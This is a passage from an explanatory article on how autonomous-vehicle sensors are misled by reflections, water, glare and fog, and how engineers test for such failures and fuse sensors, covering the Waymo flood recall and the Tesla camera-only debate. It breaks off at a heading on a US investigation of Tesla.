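Software can discard points that lie well below the road if it knows where the surface is. A 1-degree error in the car's estimated pitch shifts the estimated height of a point 30 m ahead by 0.5 m, so the test needs some tolerance. The test is also less reliable on hills, and if the lidar data has a large hole, the points that would show the height of the road may be missing.

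Reflections from glass facades make ghosts appear behind walls instead of under the road. A clear pane reflects about 8% of light that strikes it head-on, so a ghost, whose light reflects off the glass twice, has only about 0.6% of the strength of a direct echo. *Ghost-FWL* (Ikeda, Hara and colleagues, 2026) explains that newer lidars detect such weak echoes more often because they are more sensitive, which also lets them detect real objects farther away.

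Mirrors return much stronger ghosts, which an attacker can exploit. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes tests in which mirrors created false lidar objects and caused a real automated car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, to brake hard. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) reports that the materials for such an attack cost only tens of dollars. A mirrored building could produce the same geometry by accident, but the tests don't show how often that happens.

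### Geometric tests for mirror images

Bouferroum and colleagues developed a program that removes these ghosts using lidar data alone. It first looks for large, flat surfaces that could be mirrors. A point is suspicious if the straight line from the lidar to it passes through such a surface, because an opaque mirror would have blocked a direct view. The program then compares brightness. Light from a ghost reflects off the mirror twice, so a mirror that reflects 80% of the light leaves the ghost with 64% of the brightness the real object would have. Darkness alone would be a poor test because it would also flag asphalt and other dark surfaces.

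The researchers ran the program on nine recordings of the mirror attack on a real vehicle. It removed 96.3% of the false vehicle's points, and 98.3% of the points it removed were false. It left 99.99% of the other 22.9 million points untouched. The program took an average of 59 milliseconds per scan on an ordinary processor, fast enough for a lidar that scans ten times a second. In simulated drives without the program, the car stopped for the false vehicle every time, and any car following it crashed into its rear. With the program, no stops or crashes occurred.

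The program holds back points behind a suspected mirror for a few scans until it can confirm or clear them, which could delay the detection of a real object there. The rule that nothing behind the surface can return light directly also fails for glass, so a real person in a glass bus shelter could look like a reflection, although the brightness test offers some protection.

The method is poorly suited to wet roads. It removes the ground from the data before searching for mirrors, so it would not identify a puddle as a mirror. The water may also return too few points to form a surface. Bouferroum and colleagues exclude weather from the attacks they consider.

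Most lidars report only one or a few echoes for each pulse. Ikeda and colleagues instead recorded the strength of the returning light over time, in steps of about one nanosecond, or 15 cm of distance. They then trained a network to label each peak as glass, a real object, a ghost or noise. The network removed about 92% of the ghost points. When a standard object detector processed the cleaned data, it mistook 1.3% of ghosts for pedestrians, compared with 67.9% when the lidar kept only its three strongest echoes.

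The last result comes from only 102 frames and does not show how many real pedestrians the network removed. The main comparison also omits a lidar that keeps only the strongest echo, which would discard many weak ghosts without training. Ikeda and colleagues collected the labelled data in clear weather from fixed positions 3 to 20 m from the glass, and they leave water and rain to later research. *GRAR* (2026), another method for removing glass reflections, used data from stationary surveying scanners, which record a scene in far more detail than a passing car can.

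### Teaching software to recognise water

Dynamic range and geometric tests can make the sensor data more accurate, but they do not show whether a road is flooded, so software has to recognise the water itself. In an influential study at the 2018 ECCV computer vision conference, Han and colleagues added a component to an image-recognition network to direct its attention to reflections. They also published 985 labelled images of puddles, which became a common benchmark but are no longer available online.

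Malone and colleagues could not rerun the 2018 network because its published code contained errors and no trained model came with it. Instead, they rebuilt its reflection component in a newer network, trained it on images from one of their five sites and tested it at all five. They scored the network by dividing the area that both it and people had marked as water by the total area that either had marked, so a perfect score is 100%.

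The rebuilt network scored 87% at its training site but only 7% to 31% at the other four. Another model, designed to detect urban floods in video, scored 19% to 43% across the five sites. Malone and colleagues gave full marks whenever the software correctly reported no water in an image, so dry images may account for part of these scores. The results suggest that the networks learned what water looked like in particular places more than how to recognise it in general.

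Distant water was often hard to detect. In the example camera, a 10 m puddle is 116 pixels tall if it begins 10 m ahead but only 8 pixels tall at 50 m. A car at 90 km/h needs about 52 m to stop, so it would have to recognise the water from those few rows of pixels. The networks also mistook shadows and uneven road surfaces for water, which Malone and colleagues warn could cause phantom braking.

A camera image seldom shows how deep the water is. A map of the dry road could help, and Malone and colleagues recorded four of the sites again after the floods, when they were dry. If the water's edge is at a height of 12.0 m on such a map and the lowest part of the road is at 11.6 m, the water there is about 40 cm deep. The car's position must be known accurately to calculate this, and flooding can make that harder. Eight programs that identify a place from its appearance recognised every dry test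 image, but their success rates fell by 5 to 18 percentage points on average when the roads were flooded.

### The Waymo flooded-road recall

In May 2026 US regulators published a recall of 3,791 Waymo driverless cars that could enter flooded roads. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the event that led to the recall happened on 20 April, when an unoccupied car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, and that the water swept the car into a creek.

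The car detected the water, but Waymo does not say which sensor detected it, from how far away, or whether the software estimated its depth. The word "potentially" leaves open how certain the software was that the road was impassable.

Waymo reported a defect in how the car responds after it detects such water. On faster roads, the car "may slow but not stop". NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo, likewise describes software that may let the car slow and then drive into standing water. Waymo left the cause field blank and did not mention reflections or missing lidar points. The recall is therefore evidence of a wrong response to detected water, with no basis for attributing it to a mirror-like road surface.

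As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. This makes a car less likely to encounter a flood but does not correct how it responds to one. On 20 May, another unoccupied car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta before the weather service had issued any flood alert. Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had been suspended since April.

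A passenger in Atlanta described a different pattern to the local newspaper, the AJC (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). She recalled that her taxi first got stuck in a flooded church car park, and about 15 minutes later drove into a flooded road at normal speed. If she judged the speed correctly, the car may have failed to detect the water, or detected it and treated it as passable. Only the car's recorded data could show which happened.

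NHTSA's letter of 11 May required Waymo to file an amended report once it had a permanent remedy. As of early December 2026, no such report appears to be public.

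## Searching for failure conditions and testing for them

Waymo recalled its robotaxis after one drove into a flood. Engineers try to find such conditions earlier by listing what could cause errors in each sensor, creating those conditions on purpose, and driving long distances on ordinary roads to look for anything not on the list.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed chip or a programming error. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) wrote ISO 21448 for hazards that arise without such a fault, because of the limits of a sensor or its software. A separate standard covers deliberate attacks.

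ISO 21448 distinguishes a triggering condition, the circumstance that leads to a mistake, from the weakness it exposes. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The weakness is the low accuracy of the perception software. Engineers can seldom remove signs from the road, so they have to improve the software or restrict where it operates.

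*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four areas into which the standard sorts driving scenarios.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The rail crossings that made Nissan Rogues brake were in Area 3 until someone linked them to the braking, which moved them to Area 2. If Nissan's new software works, the crossings are now in Area 1. The goal is to reduce the risk from both hazardous areas, but a successful search makes Area 2 larger at first, so a growing list of known hazards can be a sign of progress.

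Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) summarise the process in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. Engineers first identify harmful behaviour, such as unintended braking, and decide how much risk is acceptable. They then look for conditions that trigger the behaviour, modify the system if necessary, test it against known and unknown hazards, and keep monitoring it after release.

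ISO is preparing a second edition of the standard. It reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to ISS, Serbia's standards institute.

### Guide words for cameras

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. A team divides a system into parts, lists the properties of each part and applies guide words such as "more", "less", "no" and "other than" to every property. For a pipe, the team might apply "less" to "flow" and ask what would happen if the flow dropped.

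In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted this method to computer vision. They followed light from its source through the air, off one or more objects, into the lens and sensor chip, and then through the software. This gave them seven parts with 52 properties. They also added guide words for space and time, such as "spatial periodic" for regular patterns, for a total of 17. At least three people covered each part, and after a year the team had produced 947 entries. A later thesis, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, gives the number as over 1,000.

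Consider a striped fence beside a wet road at sunset. Several entries in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* fit this scene.

| Guide word and property | Meaning in this scene | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| No texture | Flat water has no pattern of its own | Software that relies on surface patterns cannot measure the water |
| Less texture | The distant fence blurs into an even grey | Software misses the fence |
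| Other than expected texture | False coarse bars replace the fine ones | Software takes the fence for something else |
| Periodic texture | Every bar looks like its neighbour | A stereo camera matches the wrong bars and reports a wrong distance |
| More reflectance | The water acts as a mirror | Software takes a mirrored object for a real one |
| More texture in the light | Sun shining between the bars casts stripes on the road | Software takes the stripes for lane markings or an object |
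| Light source as well as the expected one | The sun's reflection appears on the road | Glare reaches the camera from below |
| Light source in front of the camera | The low sun is in view | Part of the image turns white |

The checklist covers only cameras, but an engineer can apply the same words to other sensors. For radar, an engineer can use "other than" to ask what happens if an echo returns from a different direction than the signal went out, as it can when a metal fence reflects it. For lidar, "no echo" describes the wet road case.

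Each row of the table then needs a range of test conditions. In the earlier example, a fence with bars 10 cm apart produced false colour beyond about 42 m and false bars beyond 83 m, so a test at 30 m would miss both. The tests also need to cover different sun heights. When the sun is 5 degrees above the horizon, a fence 1 m high casts a shadow about 11 m long, which can cover a whole lane. At 20 degrees, the shadow is less than 3 m long.

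A failure may also require several conditions to occur together. Three values each for bar spacing, sun height, wetness and speed give 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen combinations include every pair of values at least once, but they can miss a failure that requires three particular values.

Zendel and colleagues tested whether their list identified real difficulties. They judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to stereo cameras and looked for them in three public image collections. KITTI, a collection of German road scenes, contained the most, with 76, or about a quarter. The other two contained 34 and 57. Six stereo programs had error rates 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the areas marked as hazards as in the whole images. A follow-up paper, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017), reports that images with hazards also tended to be harder for nine programs.

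The results for KITTI are less reliable because reflections and dark surfaces also disturbed the laser scanner that supplied the reference distances. Reference data can be missing where a camera is most likely to fail, and leaving those pixels out of the score makes the camera look better than it is.

### Four ways to test

Each test method leaves out something that another can show.

| Method | What it can show | How it can mislead |
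|---|---|---|
| Adding errors to recorded data | How one controlled error affects the perception software | The recorded car does not react, and the added error may differ from a real one |
| Simulation | How the whole car reacts in many repeatable drives | The simulated sensor includes only the physics that someone programmed |
| Sensor rig | How the real sensor and its electronics respond | Artificial targets are simpler than real objects |
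| Track or road driving | How real sensors, surfaces and weather act together | A track contains only chosen hazards, and ordinary driving rarely meets unusual ones |

Adding errors to recorded data is quick because the recordings already have labels that mark the real objects. In *Augmenting Image Data Sets With Water Spray Caused by Vehicles* (2021), von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann calculated the paths of droplets that wheels throw up and drew the spray into road photographs. Average precision for cars, a score that rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections, fell by 7.6% with spray for 50 km/h and by 10.4% for 110 km/h. They lacked suitable pictures of real spray, so they could judge the realism only by eye. A single photograph also does not show what lies behind the camera, so they built the reflections in the droplets from pieces of the same picture.

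Engineers should add a simulated error at the stage where the real one would occur. False bars drawn on a finished image bypass the colour filter and the image processor, so engineers should instead start with a much higher-resolution image and sample it as the camera would. Similarly, interference added to a radar's digital samples cannot overload its receiver, as real interference can.

In a simulation, the car's response changes what its sensors detect next, which a recording cannot reproduce. A program can also search for failures by itself. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that generates layouts and flags an Area 3 scenario when the navigation software breaks a safety limit. The system describes each layout in coarse steps, with features such as clutter, hidden objects and narrow passages. These layouts can expose planning errors,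 but they lack the fine detail needed to reveal aliasing.

Engineers can test the radar sensor itself on a rig with an echo generator, which receives the radar's signal and sends it back with a delay that sets the apparent distance and a frequency shift that sets the apparent speed. Rohde & Schwarz's *Test automotive radar interference mitigation*, a manufacturer's product page, describes a generator that creates several moving targets and adds interference to their echoes. Engineers can synchronise the interference with the radar to produce, on demand, the rare match in timing that creates a ghost target.

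The artificial targets usually act like single points, while a real bridge has many reflecting corners. Camera rigs, by contrast, can add errors. If the rig shows the camera a scene on a monitor, the monitor's pixels can cause moiré.

Track testing adds the real road surface and the complete path from sensor to brake. But passing the steel-plate test in the US braking standard shows only that a car tolerates that plate on a dry track. Testing on ordinary roads can expose hazards that nobody thought of, though the tester cannot choose when they appear.

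### When artificial errors are too clean

Simulations often start with flat water or a perfectly smooth barrier, which produces an exact mirror image. Ripples and curved guardrails distort real reflections, so a filter that relies on symmetry may remove every simulated ghost but fail on real ones. A perfect mirror can also make simulated ghosts stronger than real ones, which exaggerates the danger.

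Simulations can underestimate tracking errors if the simulated noise changes at random from one frame to the next. Suppose 1% of frames contain a false object and the tracking software requires three detections in a row to confirm an object. If the errors are independent, the chance that three given consecutive frames all contain a false object is one in a million. On a real road, the reflection that caused the first error is usually still there a moment later. If each false detection has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance rises to 0.8%, about 8,000 times as high.

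Engineers can check a simulation by recording a real scene, rebuilding it in the simulator and comparing the two sets of sensor data. The false detections should match in strength, position and duration. A simulated image that looks realistic to a person may still fail this comparison.

### The camera experiments of Ceccarelli and Secci

In 2022, Ceccarelli and Secci published a broad set of experiments with artificial camera errors. The networks they tested are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

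They turned their list of camera failures into 130 settings. These covered wrong brightness, blur, scratches, dirt, rain, flare, condensation, ice, missing colour, fine banding, dead pixels, noise and several skipped steps in image processing. They applied each setting to 480 KITTI images to test four single-camera detectors (FastBox, SqueezeDet, SqueezeDet+ and ResNet50). For two stereo detectors, DSGN and Disp R-CNN, they used 500 image pairs and altered only one image in each pair. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the correct one by at least 70%.

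| Artificial error | Effect on average precision for cars |
|---|---|
| Dead pixels or fine banding | Small, with the largest fall from 88% to 84% |
| Scratches or dirt | Small in most cases |
| Lens flare | Single-camera detectors fell to between 57% and 60% in the least and most affected cases, and stereo detectors lost at most 13 points |
| Moderately strong blur | No detector scored above 60%, although people could still make out the cars |
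| Ice or condensation | Severe when it covered much of the image |
| Uncorrected colour fringes | Generally severe, including for stereo detectors |
| Missing colour | Single-camera detectors fell below 10%, DSGN lost much less, and Disp R-CNN failed to run |

Ceccarelli and Secci then tested driving software in CARLA, an open-source simulator. The software steered and braked using one camera with only 384 × 160 pixels. They ran 150 drives with clean images and 150 with each of 17 errors, making 2,700 drives lasting about 80 hours in total. The routes included straight roads, single turns and longer trips, in three kinds of weather. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination in time without a collision.

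The car had 4 collisions with clean images, 5 with one dead pixel and 6 with banding, differences small enough to be due to chance. Black images, heavy blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens gave the worst results. Even with a completely black image, the car finished some straight routes because nothing was in its way. Most collisions happened in turns, and the software could generally still avoid a vehicle directly ahead.

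The broken lens was among the worst errors for the driving software, although most detectors had tolerated most scratches. The two experiments used different images and resolutions, so they are not directly comparable, but a good detection score evidently does not guarantee safe driving. The banding consisted of fine lines from a faulty chip, so this result does not show that bands from flickering lamps are harmless. Each error also lasted for the whole drive, so the experiment did not test the effect of brief errors.

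### A newer benchmark and what to measure

*When and How Severely* (2026) tests a newer kind of driving model, a neural network that links images and language to driving actions. It finds the highest noise level at which the average error in the planned path stays acceptable. A single noise limit of 50 for all driving was stricter than necessary in four of the six scenarios.

The benchmark also sorts failures into six bands, because an average can hide the worst ones. If 100 planned paths are each off by 0.3 m, the average error is the same as when 97 are perfect and 3 are off by 10 m. Only the second set is likely to cause a crash. The lane-detection tests by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, are more relevant to reflections, but they measure how well lane markings are detected, not braking.

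Frame-by-frame scores have a similar weakness because they don't show whether errors are consecutive. A camera that takes 30 images a second records a stopped car 150 times in five seconds. Two detectors that each miss the car in 15 of those images get the same score. Tracking software can fill in the misses if they are scattered, but 15 in a row means the detector loses the car for half a second, in which a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s covers 12.5 m. A test should therefore count the objects the system missed or falsely detected and measure how long each error lasted.

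How long a false detection lasts also affects how dangerous the braking is. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² for as long as it detects a false object, it loses about 4 km/h in 0.2 seconds but 22 km/h in one second.

For real obstacles, the test should record when the car starts to brake as well as whether it brakes. A car travelling at 25 m/s that starts to brake at 6 m/s² only 40 m before an obstacle still hits it at about 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. Engineers should measure needless and missed braking with the same software and settings, since reducing one can increase the other.

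### How many miles are enough

Suppose a car brakes needlessly r times per mile on average. If the events are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of driving n miles without one is

e^(−r × n)

If a car brakes needlessly at random, at an average rate of r times per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without doing so is 5% when r × n is about 3. After n miles with no needless braking, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes needlessly less than once per 100,000 miles, a tester needs about 300,000 miles (480,000 km) without needless braking. Ten cars averaging 30 mph for eight hours a day would take 125 days to drive that far.

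Betschinske and colleagues, some of whom work for the supplier Continental, explain how an annex of ISO 21448 uses the same rule. Under this plan, a single event fails the test. The tester cannot keep driving until the average looks acceptable, because that would give a bad system extra chances to pass. A tester can allow for one or two events, but must decide this beforehand and drive farther.

| Events allowed | Miles required | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 per 200,000 miles | Chance of passing if it is 1 per million miles |
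|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 39% | 97% |

A car twice as good as required would thus fail the shortest test more than three times out of four. Accepting 80% confidence instead of 95% shortens that test to 161,000 miles, but then a car exactly at the limit passes one time in five instead of one in twenty.

The required distance also depends on what the tester counts. Suppose society accepts one injury crash from needless braking per 10 million miles. A tester who counts only injury crashes would need 30 million miles, but one who counts needless stops would need far fewer. If another car follows closely in 20% of those stops, its driver fails to avoid a crash in 10% of those cases, and half of the crashes cause an injury, then one stop in 100 leads to an injury crash. The acceptable rate of needless stops is then one per 100,000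 miles, which brings the test back to 300,000 miles. If following drivers fail to avoid a crash twice as often as assumed, the required distance doubles.

These figures apply to the roads, weather and software version in the test. Driving 300,000 miles on dry roads provides little evidence about wet roads, and a software update can change the rate. Replaying old recordings through the new version reduces the driving needed, but the recordings have to resemble what the new car's sensors would record.

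### Why rare conditions need directed tests

Ordinary driving is an inefficient way to test a rare condition. If a car meets a striped fence beside a wet road at sunset once every 100,000 miles on average, it will do so about three times in a 300,000-mile test. Even if the car has a 50% chance of braking falsely each time, there is a 22% chance that the tester will see no false braking there.

A directed test creates the condition repeatedly. Suppose a car passes under a low steel bridge once every 1,000 miles, and the acceptable rate of false braking at bridges is one per 100,000 miles. To meet that limit, the car must brake falsely at no more than one bridge in 100. About 300 passes without false braking would show this with 95% confidence, and a team could complete them in days.

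The calculation assumes that the frequency of bridges is known exactly. If the frequency is estimated from a survey, the survey's risk of error adds to the test's. For 95% confidence overall, the team could require 97.5% confidence in each, which raises the number of passes to about 370.

The bridges also have to be a fair sample. Three hundred passes under one harmless bridge reveal little about the others. If one in 20 bridges always causes false braking, a team has to test 59 randomly chosen bridges to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does.

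Directed tests alone cannot give a failure rate for the whole road network. If a car fails in 5 of 50 difficult scenes, the 10% failure rate depends on which scenes the engineer chose. Engineers can estimate the rate for known hazards by multiplying the failure rate in each condition by how often drivers meet that condition, then adding the results, but this leaves out the unknown hazards in Area 3. Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulation and routes chosen for their many hazards, and found none that could fully replace it.

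## Combining sensors and noticing when they can no longer see

Testing cannot find every condition that misleads a sensor, so designers combine sensors that tend to fail in different circumstances. They also add degradation detection, software that identifies when a sensor can no longer sense its surroundings well enough and then reacts or gives a warning.

### Two simple rules for a camera and a radar

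A hypothetical car's camera misses 1% of hazards and its radar misses 5%. When the road is clear, the camera reports a hazard in 0.1% of checks and the radar in 1%. The software could brake when either sensor reports a hazard, or only when both do. If the sensors err independently, multiplying their rates gives the error rates for each option.

| Rule | Missed hazards | False alarms on a clear road |
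|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1% | 0.1% |
| Radar alone | 5% | 1% |
| Brake if either reports a hazard | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| Brake only if both report it | 6% | 0.001% |

If the car brakes when either sensor detects a hazard, it misses only the hazards that both sensors miss, which is 1% × 5%, or 0.05%, of them. If it brakes only when both sensors detect a hazard, it brakes for 99% × 95%, or 94%, of real hazards.

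Each rule improves on the camera alone in one column and does worse in the other. Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms, because the road is usually clear. In a million checks that include 1,000 hazards, the "either" rule produces about 11,000 false alarms, compared with 1,000 for the camera alone. The "both" rule produces only about 10 false alarms but misses 60 hazards, while the camera alone misses 10.

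A third sensor eases the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. If a lidar misses 2% of hazards and raises false alarms in 0.5% of checks, a car that brakes when any two of the three sensors agree misses 0.17% of hazards and raises false alarms in 0.006% of checks. Both rates are lower than those of the camera alone.

### Why a shared cause sets a floor

All these results assume that the sensors' errors are independent. But wet snow can cover the camera's window and the radar's cover at the same time. If snow blocks both sensors for 0.5% of the hazards a car meets, the "either" rule misses at least that 0.5%, ten times the 0.05% in the table. Improving the radar's performance in good weather would not lower this minimum.

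A shared cause, such as a steel bridge, can also make the radar and camera give false alarms at the same time. If the radar gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases where the camera does, instead of the usual 1%, the "both" rule's false alarm rate rises tenfold to 0.01%.

A failure may come from the software that all the sensors share. In the Tempe crash, radar and lidar fed the same tracking software, which kept discarding the pedestrian's tracking history. Adding a third type of sensor to the same software might not have helped.

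Engineers can check whether two sensors' errors are independent by looking at how often one sensor misses the hazards that the other missed. In 10,000 recorded hazards, the camera in the example misses about 100. If the errors are independent, the radar misses about 5 of those 100. If it misses 50, the real rate of joint misses is 0.5%, and the rate calculated by multiplication in the table is too low by a factor of ten.

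### Weighing evidence over time

Most modern systems do not vote. They estimate how likely an object is to exist and revise the estimate with each measurement. A simple version uses odds. If one check in 1,000 involves a hazard, the odds start at 1 to 999. Each sensor's result then multiplies the odds by

chance of this result with a hazard / chance of this result on a clear road

A camera detection multiplies the odds by 99% / 0.1%, or 990, and a radar detection multiplies them by 95. The odds fall to about a hundredth of their previous value when the camera detects nothing, and to about a twentieth when the radar detects nothing.

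| Result | Chance that the hazard is real |
|---|---|
| Both sensors report it | 99% |
| Only the camera reports it | 5% |
| Only the radar reports it | 0.1% |

The weight given to each sensor should change with the conditions. If glare makes the camera miss 60% of hazards instead of 1%, the lack of a camera detection is only weak evidence that the road is clear, and a hazard that only the radar reports has a 5% chance of being real instead of 0.1%. The software can make this correction only if it detects that glare has degraded the camera.

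Repeated detections add less evidence than they would if every frame were independent, because false detections tend to persist, as the previous section explained. With independent frames, three in a row with a detection from the camera and none from the radar would raise the chance of a real hazard from 5% to 99%. But if 90% of false detections are followed by another, and the camera detects a real object again 99% of the time, a second camera detection multiplies the odds of a real hazard by only 1.1. The car gains more evidence from a view at a different angle or a closer distance.

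An estimate also lets the car respond in proportion. It can brake gently at 2 m/s² for half a second while it collects more evidence, which slows it by less than 4 km/h if the hazard turns out to be false.

Fusion software combines position measurements in a similar way. At 75 m, a radar might measure distance to within 0.2 m and sideways position to within 1.3 m, while a camera might measure distance to within 4 m and sideways position to within 0.13 m. If the software weights each measurement by the inverse of its squared error, the combined distance comes almost entirely from the radar and the combined sideways position almost entirely from the camera.

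Before combining two measurements, the software has to determine whether they belong to the same object. When a car ahead passes under a steel bridge, the radar may receive a much stronger echo from the bridge than from the car. If the software assigns the bridge's echo to the car in the camera image, it registers the car as stopped, an error that the camera alone would not have caused.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

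Tesla began removing radar from its new cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in August 2025 that "lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention", as Electrek reported. If those sensors disagree with the cameras, he asked, "which one wins?" In an earlier post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Musk said vision had become so good that radar worsened the signal-to-noise ratio. He also points out that people drive with eyes and a brain.

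The worked example gives the argument some support, since a crude rule for adding a radar made one type of error worse than with the camera alone. So does the false braking described earlier, which was caused by radar echoes from metal structures. An older radar that cannot measure height adds many doubtful detections, and a company may reasonably decide that they aren't worth the effort of sorting out.

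This does not mean that radar reduces safety in general. If the software has accurate estimates of each sensor's reliability, it can give a poor sensor little weight, so in principle an extra sensor should not make its decisions worse. In practice those estimates may be wrong, and more sensors cost money and require more computing time. The dispute is therefore largely about how well engineers can build the fusion software.

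Musk partly conceded this in private messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*, writing that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". According to Electrek, he justified Tesla's choice by saying that no such radar existed at the time. That justification is weaker today because newer radars with more antennas measure height better.

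Musk said that conflicts between sensors kept Waymo's cars from driving on highways. Three months later, Waymo began offering some customers driverless freeway rides in cars with 5 lidars, 6 radars and 29 cameras, according to *Waymo is proving Elon Musk wrong* (2025). Sensor conflicts evidently did not prevent highway driving, although Waymo may have had to work hard to resolve them.

Musk also took Volvo's decision to drop lidar from its EX90 and ES90 models as vindication. But Motor24's *Elon Musk usa recuo da Volvo para revalidar aposta da Tesla* reports that Volvo's lidar supplier, Luminar, had become insolvent. The decision therefore had more to do with Luminar's finances than with perception.

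Removing radar did not rid Teslas of false braking either, since the wave of complaints described earlier came after the switch to cameras alone.

### The case for different kinds of sensor

Sensors that use different physics are less likely to fail together. Sun glare affects every forward camera but not radar. Fog droplets are far smaller than the 4-millimetre waves of a car radar, so fog barely weakens the signal. Radar also measures closing speed directly, whereas a camera has to infer it. Sterling Anderson, a former head of Tesla's Autopilot programme, made both points in an October 2026 interview, reported in Playtech.ro's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk* (2026). Anderson is now product chief at General Motors, which is developing a system with cameras, radar and lidar.

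After more than 200 million miles on real roads, Waymo (2026) called several kinds of sensor indispensable. While training its models, the company found that visibility was far better with all three kinds than with one or more removed, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). That is the right kind of comparison, but Waymo gave no figures, and like Tesla it has a commercial interest in defending its approach.

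Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts that people can drive with eyes alone. In a talk quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, Dolgov called cameras a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human drivers, but argued that weak sensing makes progress level off too early to produce a much safer driverless car. This is the floor from the worked example, and it exists because better software can find a faint pedestrian in an image but cannot recover detail that never reached the camera.

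Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) cites an insurance institute's finding that Waymo's cars had about 65% fewer crashes than human drivers. This safety record cannot settle the dispute, because it reflects the maps, the software and the choice of roads as well as the sensors.

In October 2026, Musk said that Tesla's driverless service was restricted at night because pets are hard to see in the dark (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). Lidar would probably help because it supplies its own light, but radar gets only a weak echo from a small animal. Tesla has since tried to solve the problem in software. The November release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list better detection of small animals.

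Tesla or Waymo could provide much stronger evidence by replaying the same recordings with and without each sensor, then publishing the missed hazards and false alarms separately for clear weather, glare and fog. Neither company appears to have done so. On the evidence available, Tesla's argument is plausible for an older radar added to good cameras, but weak for glare, fog and dust, where the cameras degrade and a radar can still detect a vehicle.

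### How a car can tell that its view has degraded

Degradation detection means checking the sensor data for signs that the sensor is no longer measuring the road well. Every sign can also have a harmless cause, or be absent when the view is poor.

| Source | Sign of a degraded view | How the sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Many white pixels, low contrast or blurred edges | A snowy field also has little contrast, and a sharp foreground can hide fog farther off |
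| Radar | A raised noise floor, or fewer echoes from the roadside than usual | An open road also returns few echoes |
| Lidar | Missing ground points or a shorter range | A wet road removes ground points even when the lidar still detects vehicles |
| Two sensors together | One reports objects that the other does not | If both have degraded, they may agree that the road is clear |
| Map | Known signs or lane markings do not appear | Roadworks may have removed them |

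Fog shows how a camera system can fail to notice its own blindness. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast against the sky remains. At any other distance, the share that remains is

0.05^(distance / visibility)

When fog reduces visibility to 100 m, lane markings 20 m ahead keep 55% of their contrast, but a car 80 m ahead keeps only 9%. A program that checks the sharpness of the whole image will detect crisp markings in the lower half and may report that the camera is working well. The car's absence from the image doesn't reveal the problem, because an image of a car hidden by fog looks much like an image of an empty road.

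A neural network trained to recognise poor visibility can learn subtler signs, but gaps in its training data limit what it can detect. If people labelled the training images, they may have overlooked haze that hid a distant vehicle. The network may also analyse the same degraded images as the software it checks. A radar or lidar provides a more independent test. If the radar tracks a car at 80 m and the camera repeatedly fails to confirm it, the software can treat the camera as less reliable.

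If the detector's threshold is low enough for it to react to every patch of sun, drivers will learn to ignore its warnings, and a driverless car will keep slowing down unnecessarily. With a threshold so high that the detector reacts only to severe blindness, the warning may come too late.

### Slowing, warning and stopping

The safest speed depends on how far ahead the car can still detect an obstacle. The table assumes that the camera software needs 20% of an object's contrast, that it takes half a second to react, and that the car then brakes at 6 m/s².

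| Visibility in fog | Farthest detection | Highest speed at which the car can stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 81 m | about 100 km/h |
| 100 m | 54 m | about 80 km/h |
| 60 m | 32 m | about 60 km/h |
| 30 m | 16 m | about 40 km/h |

A driver-assistance system can hand control back to the driver instead, but that takes time. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react travels 62 m before braking and another 52 m while stopping. To avoid a stationary vehicle, the driver therefore needs a warning 4.6 seconds before reaching it. In fog with 100 m visibility, the camera does not detect the vehicle until it is 54 m away, which leaves about 2.2 seconds. The system therefore has to warn the driver about the fog before it detects anything in the road.

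Stopping is the last resort, and its safety depends on where the car stops. In fog, a car that halts in a traffic lane may be hit by a driver who cannot see it. Pulling off the road is safer, but the car must find a clear space using the sensors that have just degraded. A car that reacts early can leave the road while its sensors still have a good view.

### The US investigation of Tesla in reduced visibility

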